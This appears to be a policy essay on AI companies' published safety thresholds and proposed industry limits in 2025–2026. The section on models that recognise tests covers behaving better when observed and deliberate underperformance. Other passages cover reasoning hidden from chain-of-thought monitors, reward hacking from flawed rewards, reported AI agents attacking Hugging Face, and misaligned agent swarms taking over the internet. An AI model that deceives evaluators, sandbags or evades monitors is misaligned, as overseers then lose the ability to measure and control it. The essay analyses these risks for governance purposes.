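| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Ability to self-replicate no longer triggers safeguards automatically; longer gaps between full assessments | "ASL" now refers only to safeguards, not models |
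| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | AI-research threshold split in two |
| 2.2, May 2025 | | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports and public safety goals | No unilateral promise to pause | |
| 3.1, April 2026 | | | Automated-research threshold reworded; Anthropic may still choose to pause |
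| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request outside reviews | | |
| 3.3, May 2026 | | | Threshold for novel biological weapons reworded |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Fewer staff need to receive the unredacted Risk Report | Automated-research threshold reworded again |

Several of the changes that loosened commitments came shortly before those commitments would have applied. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before it activated ASL-3, roughly when the tests for ASL-4 would have been due. It excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard in the same month it first had to meet that standard.

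Anthropic justified the May change by arguing that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. That may be right, and a company is likely to study a threshold most closely when it's about to reach it. But the timing is also consistent with a company finding a standard too hard to meet, and outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is correct.

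### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic gave three main reasons for ending its unilateral commitment in February 2026: the tests had become ambiguous, the US government had shown little interest in safety rules, and the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to build.

In biology, for example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but such studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended.

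This ambiguity is a good reason to change the tests but a weak reason to drop the promise to pause, because Anthropic dealt with the same ambiguity in 2025 by applying the safeguards as a precaution. A stronger argument for dropping the promise is that a company might have to wait for years to reach the highest level of security while its rivals continued. RAND considers its highest level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible" and likely to need government help.

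Critics can answer that a promise to pause only matters when pausing would hurt the company. Semafor quotes a board member who contrasted the new, more flexible approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to change his mind later, and a public threshold is supposed to hold a company to its earlier decision in the same way.

Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply. It says it rejected this option because loose definitions would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The open withdrawal was better for outsiders because they could see that Anthropic had dropped the commitment, whereas they would have found it much harder to notice that a pause clause had become impossible to trigger.

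### Promises that depend on rivals

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) already included an exception of this kind. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI writes, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

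Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause about rivals. It also reported that the new framework replaced mandatory testing for the risk that models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy with voluntary consideration of that risk. This change plainly loosened the framework, whereas the clause about rivals will do so only if OpenAI uses it.

Google DeepMind published its first set of thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, in May 2024 and added one for harmful manipulation in September 2025. In the February 2025 revision of its framework, the company said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies have therefore made some of their restraint conditional on what other developers do.

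Conditional clauses can spread one company's decision to loosen its safeguards to every other company, and a small difference in wording could determine whether that happens. Suppose each of five developers publishes how many rivals must loosen their safeguards before it may do so too, and one developer loosens for its own reasons. If the other four require one, two, three and four rivals, each in turn becomes free to loosen. If the most permissive of the four required two rivals instead of one, none of them would.

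By design, these clauses also give each company more reason to loosen its thresholds when others loosen theirs, which is the condition that the model of runs requires. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a feedback loop that could follow, in which weaker commitments speed up development and faster development gives rivals more reason to weaken their own commitments.

OpenAI's conditions should slow such a cascade. A rival must actually have released a dangerous system, and the promise of a public acknowledgement makes it harder to use the clause quietly. But a cascade is still possible. If each company only has to remain more protective than the weakest one, a reckless newcomer could lead the whole industry to lower its protections almost to the newcomer's level.

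Anthropic acted earlier than OpenAI's clause would have allowed. It conceded that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful rivals carried on, "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In the model, a run starts this way, when one party leaves because it expects the others to leave. Anthropic's action doesn't prove there was a run, though, because a company that couldn't build the required safeguards would have had a reason to drop the promise even if its rivals were careful.

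The two companies also treat uncertainty differently. If OpenAI can't confirm that the risks have changed, its normal requirements stay in force. Anthropic's promises to delay development don't bind it unless it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. OpenAI's version is the safer default when companies know little about each other.

Anthropic has one clause that could raise standards. It says Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and it could add an equivalent at similar or lower cost. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a model while it catches up. Publishing details of safeguards would help this clause work, and would reveal much less about who is ahead than publishing capabilities does.

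### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

The best-documented case of a company reaching its own threshold concerns Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic would meet it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it were to "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate. The second condition became important in 2026.

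Anthropic compares the current rate of progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. The current rate must be double both, automation must plausibly be a large part of the reason, and further acceleration must look likely if the trend continues.

Under the July 2026 revision, AI that only keeps progress from slowing does not meet Anthropic's threshold. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its earlier speed without AI, and AI tools restore it to full speed. The tools have doubled the pace, but this doesn't count because progress is no faster than before. This makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway self-improvement. But the question had been open, and just before it became urgent, Anthropic settled it in a way that makes the threshold harder to reach.

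METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, had already found in May that Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before automating all of it.

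In the public version of its second Risk Report, published on 14 August, Anthropic described a considerable but less than twofold speed-up from AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2.

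METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold. At 1.97 times that rate, it would grow about 76-fold, and at twice the rate, 81-fold. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish these rates. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have thought it meant the threshold was still some way off.

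METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, one week after it revised the threshold, was low. But the reviewers thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, and that the public report understated the acceleration. However, Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July.

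On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's range was about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and that METR thought AI probably caused most of the speed-up. With the same ninefold baseline, that range corresponds to yearly growth of 17-fold to 729-fold. The evidence can't show whether Anthropic was above or below a trigger point of exactly 2.

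Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its position changed quickly in the documents it published.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told the public |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had happened before, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | It didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but was uncertain |
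| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single released model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. Anthropic made the cautious choice when it declared the threshold met based on its expectations. Benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for benchmark results would apply its safeguards late. A developer trying to game the threshold would have waited for proof.

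But expectations are harder to check than test scores. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when it expected it, and METR couldn't publish the forecasts it had seen. Outsiders therefore can't properly judge Anthropic's conclusion.

Anthropic made the announcement in an amended prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company can face lawsuits if its prospectus misleads investors, so securities law may have prompted the disclosure as much as the safety policy did. The METR review may also have contributed to the disclosure. Anthropic had the right to redact the review, so it had presumably seen METR's criticisms before publication.

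The declaration had few automatic consequences. In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy requires an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Because Anthropic based its declaration on what it expected, it could argue that it had no such model and didn't need a review unless the Trust asked for one, although METR had already carried one out. Three weeks later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its policy requires a pause at this threshold only when the conditions about competitors hold.

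### What publication achieved

Publication helped outsiders detect problems. The day after METR's report appeared, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared it with the wording of Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, hadn't seen the unredacted study, and relied only on the policy's wording and a rough public estimate of the distance to the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met four days later.

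In its regular reporting, Anthropic also disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). No one outside the company had known how incompletely Anthropic had kept its promise to have such filters. The duty to review its safeguards at fixed intervals didn't prevent the gap, but it probably made the disclosure more likely.

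Some published goals did shape what Anthropic worked on. In February 2026, it set a goal of finding ways round its own biological and chemical filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target date of 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reported on 19 October 2026 that it had met the goal. This is encouraging, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal, and the goal didn't require it to delay a product.

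Anthropic dropped its promise to pause its work even though the promise was public. Many close observers considered this a broken commitment, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that safety promises from AI companies were worthless. In an experiment in Magdeburg, students who didn't know exactly where the disaster threshold lay often bought only the cheap chips. Anthropic likewise kept less demanding commitments while the thresholds were ambiguous, and gave up the one that could have stopped its work.

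The strongest public attack came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. According to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), the organisation charged that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

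The published policies prove that the charge about pausing is accurate, but the charge doesn't address Anthropic's claim that pausing alone would leave the world no safer. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, though some may not have objected to the change in thresholds. Constantin reports that the signatories included people who want AI built as fast as possible and are unlikely to want a stricter promise to pause.

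Investors don't seem to have minded much when Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold for dangerous acceleration. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that nine days after the declaration, the company raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering ever. Some buyers may even have welcomed the declaration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as having AI improve AI, and thinks the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If so, the people buying its shares imposed little of the audience cost that is supposed to make public promises binding. Customers, employees and legislators may yet react differently.

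This record can't show that private thresholds would have lasted longer. Critics can't compare a secret threshold with its replacement, so every known case of a weakened threshold involves a published one. Simply counting broken promises would therefore make publication look worse than it is. The August report is a rare case where public and private versions can be compared, and Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private one. Outsiders learned of this only because Anthropic had let METR read both.

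## Published compute limits and pretraining scores, and how they can be gamed

It was hard to tell whether Anthropic had doubled its rate of progress because the rate has no agreed unit. Training compute has an agreed unit, the operation, and a developer usually knows the total before a run begins. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

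If a law's compute threshold stays fixed, more capable models fall below it each year as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a certain level of ability takes 10²⁶ operations today and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year. The same ability then takes 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations next year and only 10²⁵ after about 25 months. If efficiency improves twice as fast, the requirement drops to 10²⁵ in about a year.

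Limits on training compute also don't count the computing a model does while it answers a question. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that most frontier AI laws assume developers get more capable models by scaling up pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. By then, companies were already turning to "reasoning" methods, in which a model does more of its computing while answering.

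### Efficiency or avoidance

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some took far fewer. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN points out that the figure includes later training as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" leaves room for the largest models to exceed 10²⁶. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that efficiency gains since then would let Anthropic build an equally capable model with about 10²⁶.

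The evidence suggests ordinary efficiency rather than deliberate avoidance of the law. A developer deliberately avoiding the law would probably train models with just under 10²⁶ operations, or divide the work so that no single run reached that threshold. It would have no legal reason to stop far below it, since a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is as exempt as one trained with 2 × 10²⁵. Anthropic has also recommended since June that regulators lower the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

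Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the same day that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and later training. But he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶. A company could use ten times that amount on experiments to find a more efficient training method, then train the final model below 10²⁶. A regulator who sees only the final run can't tell whether the company wanted to save compute or to exempt the model from the rules.

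Secrecy about compute had also confused the debate over where to set the threshold. On 30 November, former Trump administration AI adviser David Sacks objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ associated with leading models, and that it would impose costs on smaller developers (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). In October, he had said that Anthropic's draft bill, which uses the same threshold, would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

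McCandlish's disclosure weakens the argument based on 10²⁷, since a threshold near that figure would miss most of the year's Claude models. The worry about small companies remains, because more of them will cross 10²⁵ as chips get cheaper. A legislature could use 10²⁵ only to decide which models need testing, and base the heavier duties on the test results. McCandlish also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

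AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish accepted that disclosing it has a downside. Models of AI races include only what rivals learn from a disclosure, but in this case legislators learned that a threshold already in law was set at the wrong level.

The same news is bad for treaties that rely on monitoring large data centres. Plan A, a proposal for an international slowdown, would make new training algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster big enough to use them. backslashN worries that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to use them. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities turn out to require.

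### OpenAI publishes its pretraining losses

Pretraining loss is closer to ability than compute is, because it measures what the training achieved. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all the tokens,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers also call this number log-perplexity, and raising e to its power gives the perplexity. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

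In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's losses and argued that all developers should use this measure in shared safety standards. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's codebase, which the company kept out of their training. The last column below converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigned to the correct token.

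| OpenAI model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

These small differences in loss accompanied large changes in what the models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, while OpenAI's breakthroughs on open mathematical problems came at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

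Pachocki therefore proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One such milestone could be a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers (its chain of thought). But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

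OpenAI had published its position but no trigger point. Readers could still estimate how soon it might reach the range that Pachocki considers important. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Starting from 0.732 in November, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four months at the faster rate. At the slower rate, it would reach them in about 17 and 28 months.

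Competitors can make the same calculation. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing gives them a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

The steep recent fall might not be entirely real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and that the figures may not be adjusted for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens.

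Differences in tokens are a bigger problem when the same limit has to apply to several companies. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company's system divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other's into 200, the losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6. A limit of 0.7 would stop only the second company, although the models are equally good. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that didn't adjust for this would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the line.

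OpenAI researchers quickly replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment isn't difficult. One way is to divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. All the companies would also have to test their models on the same text and keep it out of their training data.

### Anthropic's three objections

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and explaining why loss alone would make a poor limit. The curve falls from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.225 for a model that Anthropic was using only internally in November 2026. Each company tests on its own data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

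Kaplan mainly objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems and behaving well. To show how much this matters, Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
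|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do but not the most. On this view, a very low loss is a reason to worry, but a model with a high loss could still be dangerous.

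Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in that period came after pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score on its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when developers began focusing on reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A loss limit just below GPT-4's level would have missed most of this progress.

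Even when loss is falling, a given drop doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability. Anthropic's recent models illustrate this.

| Change | Fall in loss | Rise in capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet | almost none | 10.5 |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 0.002 | 4.7 |
| Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | 0.011 | 4.8 |
| Fable 5.2 to the November internal model | 0.012 | 6.9 |

METR found a similar mismatch at OpenAI. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the fall in loss sped up four to ten times in 2026, while capability scores showed no equivalent acceleration. Regulators who chose a loss limit would therefore have little idea how capable a model would be when it reached that limit.

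The second objection is that developers could game a loss limit with almost no harm to their products, because customers don't pay for a low loss. Kaplan lists several ways to do this. Engineers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and they could change that schedule. They could also train the model partly on other objectives, or let the format of the test text drift from the format the model was trained on. The model could still perform just as well after reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could happen without deliberate cheating, because a company under a limit would naturally prefer methods that happen to leave its loss higher.

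A model's loss can change while its answers stay the same. Suppose that a model answers yes-or-no questions, gets 90% of them right, and always gives its preferred answer a probability of 90%. Its loss is 0.33. If engineers lower its confidence to 60% without changing its answers, its loss rises to 0.55. It now looks worse than a model that is right only 80% of the time with 80% confidence, which has a loss of 0.50. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate model. An auditor could easily spot this particular trick by running the model and rescaling its confidence, but not from the published loss alone.

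In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could surely raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replied that perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agreed that deliberately sabotaging the score on a known dataset would be trivial. Kaplan prefers a broad capability score because a company can lower it only by making a worse product or by lying, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie.

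The curves that both companies have published could make gaming easier to detect. The companies drew them before any limit existed, when they had no reason to make their losses look high. If a company's loss later stopped falling just above a limit while its capability scores kept rising as before, an auditor would know what to investigate. This is a reason to publish a measure for some time before making it binding.

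Kaplan's third objection is that limiting only pretraining would make development riskier, because developers would turn to smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, or move ordinary text prediction into the stage after pretraining. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic rewards, and a mistake in just one reward can teach a model to seek high scores instead of doing what its developers intended.

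As evidence, Anthropic disclosed its automated audit scores for four models that had gone through the same batch of later training. The models with larger and stronger pretraining behaved better. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour.

This evidence supports the idea that good pretraining helps, but it doesn't test what a limit would do. To test that, Anthropic would have to give the same pretrained model different amounts of reinforcement learning and compare the results. Four models from one company are also a small sample, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

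OpenAI worries instead that models with stronger pretraining may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. Kaplan concedes that OpenAI found that such models completed more tasks without a chain of thought as loss fell. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become somewhat less readable, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked. Kaplan answers that the AI models used as monitors will improve along with the models they watch. That may be right, but it assumes that the monitors can still see enough of the reasoning to judge it. Both companies have identified a real danger, and limiting only one stage of training would push developers towards the other.

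Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A developer would find it harder to game all of these at once. But Anthropic and METR had struggled to measure the last one a month earlier, so including it would make the combination harder to apply as well as harder to game.

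### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may act differently in it, even if nobody at the company intended this. This probably affects pretraining loss much less than capability and behaviour scores. Suppose two models each misbehave in 4% of ordinary situations, but never when they recognise a test. Auditors will measure a rate of 3.6% if the first model recognises 10% of its tests, and 2% if the second recognises half. The second will look much safer, although it behaves no better in use.

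Anthropic's audit scores may contain an error of this kind. Of the four models Kaplan compared, Fable 5.2 had the best alignment score and was also the most aware of being evaluated, so some of its good behaviour may appear only during evaluations. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests and training as loss falls, so the problem should get worse as the results become more important.

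A capability test can mislead in the same way if a model recognises the test and holds back, which makes it appear to be below a threshold. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities that matter for AI research are already becoming harder to measure. Publishing the questions can make a test easier to recognise, because they may end up in later models' pretraining data. Keeping them secret helps only partly, since a model can also notice that a situation looks artificial.

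The best argument for keeping loss among the measures is that developers can record it before reinforcement learning begins, when the model has learned only to predict text and has not been trained to pursue goals. A model at that stage seems less likely to underperform strategically, although its developer can still manipulate the figure.

### Limits that don't depend on a score

Some researchers would rather limit the work that goes into AI progress than the models it produces. Stein-Perlman objects to any limit on trained models because developers would keep discovering better algorithms while they waited, and AI capabilities could then jump suddenly when the limit ended. The limit would also become harder to maintain, since each developer would have more to gain every month by being the first to abandon it.

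Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable. Each company would log all its chip time by type of work and publish the totals. In their illustration, pacing reduces capabilities research from 66% of compute to 20% and shifts more compute to serving customers. The cap would cover the experiments that a limit on single training runs leaves out.

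Companies could game this limit by relabelling their work. A team that improves a model's reasoning might describe its project as safety research or product development. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) therefore argues that doubtful cases should count as capabilities work. The rule hardest to game would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but it would also restrict safety research. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method wouldn't be reliable under strong pressure to cheat, but argue that further auditing could hold the error to about 6%.

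Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours a waiting period during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first. The start and end dates are easy to publish and leave little to interpret, but somebody has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable. A company could release a series of small improvements and claim that none was significant.

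### The pacing steps of autumn 2026

In September, Amodei (2026) had made the general case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The plan was to put outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinate among companies in democracies, and then coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

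| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| September | Amodei's first essay; Anthropic commits to evaluators with employee-like access |
| By late November | Companies agree under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to establish safety standards and best practices |
| 22 November | OpenAI publishes its losses and proposes common limits |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay; Anthropic adopts a 14-day waiting period and delays its next frontier pretraining run by at least six weeks |
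| 4 December | Anthropic publishes its loss curve and says most of its 2026 models used under 10²⁶ operations |

The accord gave the companies a common reference. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented discussing perplexity as a way to advance the standards that companies had agreed to set. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also noted that the accord advocates steps like Anthropic's use of evaluators. Public proposals may also be useful because companies can't negotiate everything in private. Amodei warned in his first essay that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

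Restraint so far has been modest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used an AI Futures Project forecasting model to estimate how long each measure would delay dangerous capabilities.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
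| 60 to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimates for the longer waiting period generously assume that it covers every small improvement. All these estimates depend on one model of an unprecedented process, but the ranking makes sense because a delayed training run can benefit from six more weeks of algorithmic research, whereas a waiting period keeps the newest model out of that research.

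Lifland still welcomes the 14-day period as practice. The commitment is small, and Anthropic adopted it as an experiment. OpenAI also reportedly paused training during the autumn. A reported pause reassures rivals less than one they can check, since a company could continue the same research on smaller models.

### Reciprocity and racing

Anthropic published comparable data twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Kaplan described this as "responding in kind". Such data had been among the companies' most closely guarded secrets. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that the unredacted version of METR's November report on Anthropic contained similar scores. If so, Anthropic withheld them from the public in early November and changed its mind within a month, after OpenAI's disclosure.

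Anthropic may have been responding to outside commentators as much as to OpenAI. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had, METR's Ajeya Cotra hoped that other companies would follow, and on 30 November Mowshowitz called on Anthropic by name to publish its scores. The scores also made Anthropic look good, because they showed that it had an internal model well ahead of its best released one. A company with embarrassing scores would have found it harder to follow OpenAI's example. Commentators have called on Google to publish too, and its response will be a better test because two rivals have now gone first.

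Anthropic shared information in return but didn't accept the limit. It rejected loss as the main trigger, and the two companies still haven't agreed on a number, start date or milestone. The exchange did improve the proposal. Within two weeks, outsiders and a competitor had identified the problems with tokens, reinforcement learning and easy manipulation. Legislators might otherwise have discovered these problems only after writing a loss limit into law.

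There is no direct evidence yet that the disclosures made any company race. Two weeks is too short to tell, because companies plan large training runs months ahead. But each company has given the other a reason to hurry. OpenAI now knows that Anthropic's November internal model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index, against 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The 9.9-point gap is about as large as the gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in their public ones, so the true gap may be smaller. OpenAI also has a stronger unreleased model, for which Anthropic had no capability score.

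In the race models, news like this is most dangerous when two developers are nearly level and a small advantage decides the outcome. The published figures allow both companies to believe they are close. They also show that each has a model much more capable than those the public can use, which may reassure a company that feared it was far behind or alarm one that thought it was ahead.

At the pace METR measured, an OpenAI model would reach a loss of 0.70 around February 2027, and Anthropic's delayed pretraining run could begin in January. The companies have about ten weeks to agree on a common limit if they want it to apply before OpenAI enters the range that worries Pachocki.

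## Disclosure to regulators, evaluators and rivals only

OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves. There are also five main ways for a developer to show its evidence to a smaller audience.

| Arrangement | Who learns what | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Public threshold, secret test | Everyone learns the threshold and the result; only the examiner knows the questions | The test, from developers who would train for it and attackers who would learn from it |
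| Redacted report | The public reads the conclusions; a regulator or reviewer reads everything | Dangerous details and trade secrets |
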